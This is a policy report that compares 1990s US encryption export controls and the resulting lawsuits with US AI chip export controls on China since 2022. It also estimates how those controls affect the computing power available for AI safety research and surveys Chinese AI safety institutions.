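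Enforcement was especially awkward on the internet. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Someone else posted it online, where foreigners could copy it. By 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation, which the Justice Department closed without charges in January 1996. The committee suggested that officials worried less about a few copies abroad than about the prospect of millions of users, but the regulations did not distinguish between the two.

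### The lawsuits and the end of the strict rules

Several disputes were about whether publishing code was more like publishing a paper or shipping a product. The State Department allowed the export of cryptographer Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code, but refused to allow the export of a disk containing the same code. Officials reasoned that an adversary using the book would have to type in the code and could make mistakes.

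Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, sued the government in February 1995. He had designed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, distribute a program that used it and discuss both at open meetings. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

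Late that year President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rules favoured "recoverable" products, which allowed authorised access to the keys. Companies could export these at any strength after one review. Until January 1999, they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they committed to developing recoverable ones.

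Bernstein's case continued against the Commerce Department. In May 1999 Judge Fletcher, writing for an appeals panel, found that the department's rules burdened scientific expression and gave officials "boundless discretion". In September Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, which left the law unsettled.

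Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar challenge. He taught encryption in his computer law course and worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) describes a dispute like the one over the book and the disk. The Commerce Department let Junger export a printed chapter containing code but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In April 2000, the appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back to the lower court.

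By then the government had loosened the rules. Congress considered encryption bills in 1999 but passed none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any key length to most countries after a one-time review. It also allowed programmers to post source code publicly if they notified the government. FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* warned that terms such as "publicly available" had long, convoluted definitions and that many exporters would still need lawyers. A volunteer project could therefore still find it simpler to keep its encryption work outside the United States.

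Licensing statistics are a poor measure of how restrictive the earlier system was. In fiscal year 1999, officials approved 1,517 of 1,749 encryption applications, denied only 20, and returned the rest without a decision. But vendors had told the National Research Council a few years earlier that they did not apply when officials informally indicated that a product would be rejected, and those abandoned exports would not count as denials.

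### How the work moved abroad

The rules covered exports from the United States and technical help that Americans gave to foreigners. They generally did not cover code that foreigners wrote abroad without such help, and anyone could import encryption into the United States. A Finnish company could therefore sell a strong encryption program in both Paris and Chicago, while a Chicago company needed a licence to sell an equivalent program in Paris.

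Companies could not avoid US export rules by sending American programmers abroad. A large US bank told the committee that one US citizen working on its encryption software in England could "taint" the product and bring it under those rules. This gave companies a reason to use foreign programmers outside the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that RSA, Sun and PGP's commercial owner had bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so that they could ship products from countries with looser controls.

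RSA's Australian subsidiary is the best-known example. Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two programmers in Australia, had written SSLeay, free software that implements the encryption used for secure websites. RSA hired them in the late 1990s and opened an office in Australia to develop encryption products. Other programmers continued SSLeay as OpenSSL, which became part of much of the internet's basic software.

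OpenBSD, a free operating system run from Calgary, Canada, similarly relied on people outside the United States to write its strong encryption code. Americans could still work on the rest of the system. The restriction thus affected who wrote which parts of a project, which a count of projects by country would not show.

These cases fit the definition of displacement only loosely. Young and Hudson were already in Australia, so RSA moved investment and perhaps future jobs there, but no researcher left California. OpenBSD's founder lived in Canada and might have based the project there anyway. The controls gave people a good reason to keep encryption work abroad, but the cases do not show how much of it Americans would otherwise have done at home.

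Companies could also legally sell a product's source code without encryption to a foreign firm that would add it, or cooperate with an independent foreign developer. In early 1996 RSA announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software, possibly stronger than anything it could easily export from the United States. The controls may have encouraged an American company to support research in a country that US officials distrusted.

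Foreign companies also gained customers. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold software that raised the security of 40-bit American browsers to 128 bits for online banking. By 1998 it had about 250 employees and half of Europe's internet banking market, according to a US government advisory group. Encryption brought in no more than 10 per cent of its revenue, but had helped it enter a much larger business. Hoffman and colleagues quoted several other European firms that advertised that they were free from American rules.

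The Financial Cryptography conference is weaker evidence of displacement. It began in 1997 on Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, where speakers from different countries could meet without being subject to US rules on foreign visitors, though US law still applied to American speakers. The conference met on other islands in the region after 2000, when the strict export rules had ended, so avoiding those rules cannot have been the only reason to meet there.

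### What the product surveys show

The National Research Council's 1996 study is the most careful of the three main sources on the controls' effects, although it did not measure them statistically. Its committee took evidence from companies, officials and users, examined foreign product literature, and concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies accounted for more than half of world information technology sales, and few foreign competitors built encryption into general products such as word processors.

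The committee was cautious about how much of the slow uptake to attribute to export law. Few people in the United States used encryption either, so a lack of interest explained part of the low use abroad. The committee could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100, because vendors could not say how many customers they had lost or whether those customers cared about encryption. Some companies would speak only in confidence because they feared that criticism might harm future licence applications.

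Opponents of the controls often cited counts of foreign encryption products. Trusted Information Systems, a US security company, began a count in 1993 and had found 656 foreign and 963 American products by December 1997. Hoffman and colleagues updated the foreign count in 1999 by posting requests to specialist mailing lists, checking trade publications and searching the web. They found 805 products from 35 countries. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group, paid for part of the work.

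Some of the increase of 149 products came from better searching rather than growth. Mexico's count rose from one to six because the researchers found a company, in existence since 1996, with five products. The update, which took three weeks, did not recount American products, so it could not show whether foreign developers were gaining ground on Americans.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), after the strict rules had ended. They collected suggestions from readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, then searched app stores, code repositories and other websites.

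| Survey | Foreign products | US products | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Information Systems, 1997 | 656 | 963 | 59% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 1999 | 805 | not recounted | – |
| Schneier and colleagues, 2016 | 546 | 304 | 35% |

The 2016 total also includes 15 products without an identified country. The American share was much lower than in 1997 even though the United States had relaxed its rules in between, so the controls are a poor explanation for the whole decline. Much of it may come from differences in method or the growth of software industries elsewhere. Very few products from 1999 were still on the 2016 list, and neither survey was presented as complete.

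These surveys show that foreign customers had alternatives to American encryption, but not how many people used them or how good they were. A free program with ten users counts as much in these surveys as a product used by millions. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but physical copies of fewer than a tenth of them. When the National Research Council's committee looked at some of the foreign brochures and manuals, it found several products that allowed dangerously short or predictable keys. It had no reason to think that comparable American products were better.

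Product counts are even less informative about research, because a programmer can build a product from someone else's published method without discovering anything new. At least 36 foreign products in the 1999 survey used Blowfish, which Schneier had designed in the United States, and at least 123 used Triple DES, which was based on an IBM design. Others used the Swiss method IDEA or the Canadian method CAST-128. American research was therefore reaching foreign developers while the rules restricted American products.

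Even the country assigned to a product can be misleading. Schneier and colleagues assigned countries based on a company's headquarters, a project's contact address or, if necessary, the country where it had registered its web address. They placed OpenSSL in Australia, although programmers in many countries contributed to it. They noted that small companies and informal projects could easily change their official home, as the communications company Silent Circle did when it moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014.

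### Did academic research move too?

Academic cryptography remained international and active in the United States. The *Crypto 81 proceedings*, published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, list speakers from West Germany, Sweden, Israel and Britain at an American conference in 1981. An NSA official joined a panel there on national and commercial security. Foreign and American researchers could therefore still meet openly a few years after Meyer's letter, though one programme cannot show whether there would have been more exchange without the rules.

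Foreign cryptographers were strong by the late 1990s. When the US government invited designs for a new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 1997, ten of the 15 candidates came from abroad, and it chose a Belgian one. A later American standard, SHA-3, also came from outside the United States. This is only weak evidence that the controls drove research away, because the SHA-3 competition took place after the rules had eased, and a country can develop strong researchers without attracting any from America.

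Hoffman and colleagues rejected the idea that the technology was "slipping away" from the United States. They thought that expertise was already widespread and that many foreign entrepreneurs had trained in America before building companies at home. Their explanation fits the AES entries at least as well as displacement does. Training at US universities may have helped foreign cryptography more than export law did by discouraging American companies.

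A better test would be a difference-in-differences study that compared American cryptography papers with those in a neighbouring field, such as coding theory (the study of correcting errors in messages), and also followed researchers' careers. The case for displacement would be stronger if American cryptographers had left academic posts or moved abroad more often than researchers in the other field. The product surveys contain none of this information.

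Cryptographers who were free to publish still faced obstacles to research. They often need working code to test whether a method is fast and secure, and the Bernstein and Junger cases began because the rules treated that code differently from a printed explanation. Sharing work privately could also be harder than publishing it. Some vendors told the National Research Council that the rules on technical data affected their potential hires much more than they affected universities, where academic freedom gave some protection.

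Cryptographers still worried about similar rules long after 2000. Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act of 2012 extended export controls to electronic transfers of controlled technology, such as an email to a foreign colleague. In 2015 cryptographers from many countries signed a petition against the law, arguing that it could criminalize ordinary research and teaching. Australia had amended the law earlier that year, and it exempted basic scientific research, but the boundary between basic and applied work was unclear. The petition alone is not evidence that anyone left Australia or abandoned a project.

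### Weak encryption after 2000

The old limits caused security problems long after exporters no longer had to follow them. Under the 1992 arrangement, exportable software could use public keys of no more than 512 bits to exchange the shorter secret keys that encrypted messages. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys because attackers can break them with mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value. Many programs kept the 512-bit option so that they could communicate with older export versions.

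In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited this leftover code. An attacker who could interfere with a connection between a browser and a website could make them use an export-strength key, then break it and read or alter the traffic. FREAK targeted RSA keys, and Logjam targeted keys for the method Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. The flaws affected users in the United States as well as abroad, some 15 years after the liberalisation. Software makers fixed them by removing the weak options and requiring longer keys.

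### Why chips are different

Encryption software was difficult to contain because it could be copied without limit at almost no cost. A foreign programmer could also write a replacement using a published method and an ordinary computer. The National Research Council's committee pointed out that one country with weak controls was enough to produce a competitor. But it thought officials could control encryption hardware much as they controlled traditional weapons.

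Advanced AI chips are also physical objects, so a smuggler cannot copy them the way he could copy software. Making more requires a factory that few companies can build or operate. RSA could reach its foreign customers by hiring programmers in Australia, but a laboratory that lacks chips cannot get them by hiring engineers. Controls on chips should therefore be harder to avoid than controls on encryption software, at least until the target country can make comparable chips itself.

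Even the encryption controls had some effect while American companies dominated the market. Foreign buyers could find separate encryption programs, but few could find popular office software with strong encryption built in. Chip production is more concentrated and much harder to enter, so governments that restrict chip exports have more control over supply. That control also gives the target country a strong reason to invest in its own chip industry. The committee cited earlier cases in which foreign competitors emerged soon after the US imposed strict controls on advanced technology, but cautioned that the timing did not prove the controls were the cause.

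The comparison with cryptography is closer for the parts of AI safety research that researchers can copy. Papers, testing software and open-weight models can cross borders as easily as PGP did, and controls on model weights face some of the same problems as controls on code. Researchers can also use chips without importing them by renting computing power from a data centre abroad, if the owner and the law allow it.

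## US chip controls on China since 2022

The United States has required licences to export the fastest AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. By December 2026 the government was willing to license some powerful chips again, but few were reaching Chinese users. The effect on AI safety research depends mostly on the size of the experiment. On the slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, fine-tuning a small model takes most of a day instead of an afternoon, and training a very large model takes more than six months instead of one.

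### How the rules measure a chip

AI chips do huge numbers of multiplications and additions, and manufacturers rate them by how many they can do per second. A chip works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, at some cost in precision. BIS therefore multiplies speed by the length of the numbers to get a score called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

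A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its highest score counts. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its score there is the same. The H20, Nvidia's chip for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, so the H100 is about 6.7 times as fast. BIS does not count the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for cases where half the numbers are zeros and the chip can skip them.

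### The rules from 2022 to 2024

The first restriction came in late August 2022, when US officials told Nvidia in a private letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia disclosed this a few days later. On 7 October, BIS published a general rule covering chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included data speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, which constantly have to share results.

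Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the same 16-bit speed as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy them without a licence for about a year. Jin and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models.

On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a measure called performance density, a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. This made it harder to get around the rule by selling several small, fast chips in place of one large one. The strictest tier now covered chips with a score of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and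 a density of at least 3.2. The H20, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, falls just outside both tiers.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | When China sales first needed a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2022 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | October 2023 |
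| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | October 2023 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | From its release |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | April 2025 |

The score leaves out memory, which matters a lot for running models. The H20 reads its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3.35. On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in AI chips. It also restricted more of the machines that make advanced chips and added more Chinese organisations to the Entity List. These measures mainly targeted China's ability to produce its own AI chips.

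### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the government also stopped exports of the H20 by requiring a licence for it. Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on unsold stock. Three months later, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, which matches the H100's processing speed and has more memory. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began judging applications case by case. The new policy covers chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000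 AI Chips for China* (2026), applicants must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own users and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. The government also collects a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, because they pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimated that the new policy could shrink the gap between the fastest controlled chip and the fastest chip available to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That 6.7-fold reduction matches the ratio of the H200's speed to the H20's. They also found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a 23.6-fold gap equals about six and a half years of progress, and a 3.54-fold gap about two and a half.

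An export licence does not mean that the chips have been delivered, though. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that are normally confidential. According to its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026. The tables, dated 11 May, mark the approved chips "Approved, not shipped".

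In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By then China was also restricting imports. Its government let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries in August under its own import licences, but most of the chips the US had approved for each company had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

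In November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

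These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the quarter's sales had included all the chips in Hong Kong, Nvidia would have received at most $4,000 for each, a small fraction of an H200's normal price. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted them as sold, or other traders had brought some of them in. Either way, US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing, not Washington, was keeping those chips from mainland users.

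### What is allowed in December 2026

| Chips | US rule | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and comparable chips | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal | No legal route to mainland China in any quantity |
| H200, AMD MI325X | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case | Nvidia has stopped shipping; Beijing limits imports |
| H20 | Licence needed since April 2025; the administration agreed in July 2025 to allow sales | Much slower than the H200 |
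| Chips below all the thresholds | Generally no licence, except for certain buyers and military uses | Available |

The rules depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that selling advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China requires a licence, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in enforcement before that, though Trump officials disputed that the gap existed. A November 2026 rule extended licensing to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

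Congress may soon tighten the rules again. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose approval was needed, agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes all three. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Another would require companies to track where their chips go, and the third would restrict chipmaking equipment from Dutch and Japanese firms. None had become law as of 4 December.

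The best Nvidia chip legally available in China has changed several times since 2022. This uncertainty could discourage researchers there from planning large experiments, even when the rules allow them.

### Which safety research needs the restricted chips

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it processes, each a word or part of a word. Suppose a team wants to fine-tune an existing model of 8 billion parameters, meaning to train it a little further, on 100 million tokens. It might be testing whether a small amount of harmful text can undo the model's safety training. The job takes

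6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Chips run below their rated speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of rated speed, one H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and finishes the job in 3.4 hours, while one H20 takes 22.5 hours.

The 40 per cent figure is a realistic assumption. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported using about 2.7 million H800 chip-hours, which implies that the chips ran at roughly 35 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed.

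The table applies the same method to other kinds of work. Running a model on text without training it takes about two operations per parameter per token, instead of six.

| Task | Chips | Time on H100s | Time on H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter model as it reads 100 million tokens | 1 | 1.1 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Fine-tune the same model on 100 million tokens | 1 | 3.4 hours | 22.5 hours |
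| Have a 400-billion-parameter model read 10 billion tokens of test material | 16 | 15 days | 98 days |
| Train a model with 10²⁵ operations | 10,000 | 29 days | 195 days |

The H20 is slower by the same factor in every row, but the consequences differ. The first two rows are typical of interpretability research on small models, which the controls slow very little. A student who starts such a job on an H20 in the evening has the result the next day, and if one chip is too slow, a university can probably find a few more.

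The last row shows a training run of the size that leading developers reached around 2023. To study how a dangerous tendency develops during such training, a researcher has to repeat the run with something changed. Four runs in succession would take about four months on H100s. On H20s they would take more than two years, and the models would be out of date by then. A laboratory could match the H100s' speed by using 67,000 H20s instead of 10,000, but it would have to buy, connect and power them all. Few safety researchers anywhere can do experiments of this size, and nearly all of them work for the companies that train the models. In China, those companies need the same scarce chips for both safety tests and products.

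Large-scale testing is a less clear case, because the H20 is relatively good at producing text. To write each new token, a chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory, which is about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. In a single conversation, memory speed limits an H20 to 250 tokens per second and an H100 to about 210. A chip can also serve many conversations each time it reads the parameters, until processing speed becomes the limit. By a simple calculation, the H20 reaches that limit at about 37 simultaneous conversations and the H100 at nearly 300. The choice of chip therefore matters little to a team that asks a model a few hundred questions, but a great deal to one that runs tens of thousands of long tests in which the model has to read pages of earlier steps.

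The comparison also depends on which chips a group can get. The Chinese internet companies that received about 10,000 H200s each could complete the last row's training run in a month. The buyers that EconoTimes names from the licence records are all companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the car maker BYD. A university group would have to rent computing time from one of them, work with one, or use older or domestic chips.

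### How computing power is divided between countries

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 AI supercomputers and gives the best-known estimate of national shares of AI computing power. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. The estimate predates the H200 licences, and the shares could have changed since then because computing power is growing so quickly.

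The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total capacity, so the shares depend heavily on which machines are missing, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose theirs. If the data had captured 20 per cent of American capacity, 10 per cent of Chinese capacity and 15 per cent of everyone else's, the true shares would be about 63 per cent for the United States and 25 per cent for China. The United States would still have a large lead, but a smaller one than the data show.

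The estimate also counts machines by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing performance in the data, so a country's share is a poor guide to what its academic safety researchers can use. An American university group may well have fewer chips than a mid-sized Chinese technology company.

### Do the controls work?

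The controls are meant to slow China's development of advanced AI, and there is decent evidence that they have made it harder. Suppliers sought permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, which they probably would not have done if Chinese buyers had been content with domestic ones. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A fixed limit also becomes more restrictive over time. Chip speeds double every 1.43 years, so the speed of the best American chips relative to any fixed threshold roughly quadruples every three years.

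Smugglers also bring computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, acknowledged to senators in December. Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't show that they fail, because smuggled chips cost more and are harder to collect in the tens of thousands that a large training run needs.

Critics of the controls point out that Chinese developers have done well despite them. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) describes labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals. Falling costs have helped. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that running a model as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024, a far larger change than the 6.7-fold difference between an H20 and an H100. But the same savings are available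 to American developers. They make it cheap to catch up with an old model but help much less in catching up with a new one.

The more serious objection is that the controls may push China to build up its own chip industry. Experts AFP consulted expected tighter restrictions to reduce China's chip supply in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. An earlier study that Jin and colleagues discuss found that such restrictions appear to have spurred Chinese firms to replace foreign technology. Beijing also refused to let in hundreds of thousands of H200s, which it probably would have accepted if it had expected its industry to depend on Nvidia for another decade.

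Both sides could be right over different periods, if the controls delay China for some years and China then stops needing American chips. Whether the controls succeed is almost a separate question from how they affect safety research. A chip shortage that slows the training of a powerful model also slows the experiments that would show whether the model is safe. Whether the shortage reduces the need for those experiments by as much depends on how far behind Chinese models are, and recently they have not been very far behind.

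### How Chinese developers and researchers responded

The most detailed evidence on what people did when chips became harder to get is the study by Jin and colleagues. It counted forks of software projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for five weeks on either side of four American policy events:

- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidised chipmaking in the United States
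- the export controls of 7 October 2022
- the expanded controls of 17 October 2023
- the controls of 2 December 2024

Compared with the week before each event, language-model projects gained one extra fork (copy) per project every seven weeks in the China-associated group and one every year and a half in the US-associated group. The difference was largest around events that directly restricted access to chips. The study also made the same comparison for software unrelated to language models and subtracted one result from the other to remove effects common to all Chinese developers.

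The study traced the shift towards efficiency research by searching the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six kinds of work that save computing power. It then compared the number of Chinese and American contributions.

A shortage of chips could well push researchers to work on efficiency. This may draw some of them away from safety topics, but methods that use less computing power also let small groups do safety experiments that once needed a large laboratory.

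### Why the pattern does not prove cause

The fork counts don't record nationality, so Jin and colleagues assigned each fork to a country by the hour at which it happened, with hours 0 to 17 going to China and the remaining six to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study did too, the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but they also include the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. The longer window would contain more forks, and so show a larger absolute rise, even if copying had grown by the same percentage everywhere. This could explain a twelvefold difference only if forks were spread very unevenly across the day, so the result probably reflects a real difference, though it may be smaller than it looks and less attributable to China.

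Timing raises other doubts. China's National Day holiday ran from 1 to 7 October 2022, so the baseline for Chinese activity was low in the week before the first export rule. Comparing with other software should remove most of this effect, but not the effects of several events specific to AI. For example, DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of that month's controls, and a popular new Chinese model would lead Chinese developers to copy language-model code even without new controls. The October 2022 rule was also not a surprise, because Nvidia had disclosed its letter from the government at the end of August. Some developers may have reacted then, in the weeks that the study attributes to the CHIPS Act.

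The result on research topics has a simpler weakness. It rests on the difference between Chinese and American counts, not on the share of each country's research that deals with efficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that efficiency is always 10 per cent of AI research in both countries:

| | China, all AI | China, efficiency | US, all AI | US, efficiency | Difference in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
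| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| After | 3,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 150 | +150 |

The measure rises by 150 although nobody in either country has changed topic. Chinese AI research was already growing faster than American research, so that growth probably accounts for part of the increase the study found. A paper with ten Chinese authors also counts ten times as much as a paper with one, so larger teams would raise the figure too. Dividing by each country's total would be an easy improvement.

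Jin and colleagues describe their findings only as patterns consistent with a response to the controls. A study could better test causation by comparing Chinese groups that depended on restricted chips before 2022 with Chinese groups in the same field that did not, for example because they worked on theory or already used domestic hardware. Both would have experienced the same funding, pandemic and excitement over ChatGPT. Many papers name the chips used in the research, so the information exists. The three-month halt in H20 sales in 2025 could offer another test, but it was probably too short to affect papers that take a year to write.

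### Chinese open-weight models as research material

The controls may also have affected safety researchers outside China indirectly, by encouraging Chinese developers to release open-weight models. Chinese developers have released many of these models, including more than 100 in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai moved from a mixed strategy towards openness. Jin and colleagues suggest that the chip shortage encouraged this, because others can run and improve an open model on their own hardware, which makes better use of scarce computing power. China's government was promoting open-source software as early as 2015, so the controls can at most have strengthened an existing policy.

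Researchers in both countries have adopted the models. The study searched preprints for the names of five model families: Qwen and DeepSeek from China, Llama and Gemma from the United States, and Mistral from France. Chinese and American researchers mentioned the Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Authors at companies modestly preferred models from their own country but also used the other country's. American patents, however, often name Llama, ChatGPT or Claude and almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to lawyers' caution about what to disclose.

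A model's name in an abstract shows only that the paper involves the model in some way, and the study did not separate safety research from other work. Still, safety researchers have particular reasons to want open weights. Studying how a model works internally requires access to its parameters and intermediate results, which a company's online service does not provide. Testing how easily further training removes a model's safeguards requires the same access. A researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo with one good chip can do both with a small Qwen model. Her findings may not hold for the largest closed models, and often only the developers of those models can check.

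Open release also creates work for safety researchers. Jin and colleagues analysed 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models on a public leaderboard, of which 189 were official releases and 1,792 were versions that other people had adapted. In every size class, the best of the adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on tests of ability. An adapted version may respond differently from its parent to dangerous requests, so a safety test of the official release covers only a small part of what people use.

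If the controls did encourage Chinese companies to release their models, they changed what researchers elsewhere study without causing anyone to relocate. Counts of papers by affiliation would not show that change.

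## AI safety work in Chinese labs and institutes

Chinese researchers published 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, nearly four times the monthly average two years earlier. Most of the leading research groups are at universities, while the companies that train China's strongest models seem to employ few safety specialists. American chip controls probably don't lead companies to cut most safety tests, because these tests need very little computing power compared with training. Some people in the Chinese AI industry argue that the controls do make models less safe, because a company short of computing power will cut testing. Their argument is more plausible for safety research that involves training large models.

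### Who does the work

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the closest thing China has to a national testing centre. It is a government-backed institution that mainly aims to support the Chinese AI industry, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a guide to Chinese bodies that resemble other countries' AI safety institutes. The laboratory trains its own models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform. Its researchers also wrote SALAD-Bench, a safety test with questions on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological harm. They assessed some 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of about 100 pages. Their findings resembled those of Western laboratories, according to the newsletter Import AI.

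Building large models has given the laboratory's staff the engineering experience to test them, but it also makes the laboratory a competitor of the companies whose models it might evaluate. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society collection on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release.

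Several state bodies share the work of setting standards and checking models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety assessments that companies can register for (ChinAI, 2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released the third version of its safety framework in September 2026. In July, the authorities started building a safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

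The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that little had been publicly reported about it. It is a network of existing organisations, so its creation did not necessarily add researchers or chips. Graylin and colleagues describe a rough division of labour: groups in Shanghai build the technical tools for testing, while groups in Beijing, including Tsinghua University's governance institute, work out which risks to test for and how to set international standards.

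Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that counts Chinese safety papers, also tests models. On 26 November 2026 it published an evaluation that DeepSeek paid for. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. The model's name suggests a version from 13 August, in which case the results came out about three months later.

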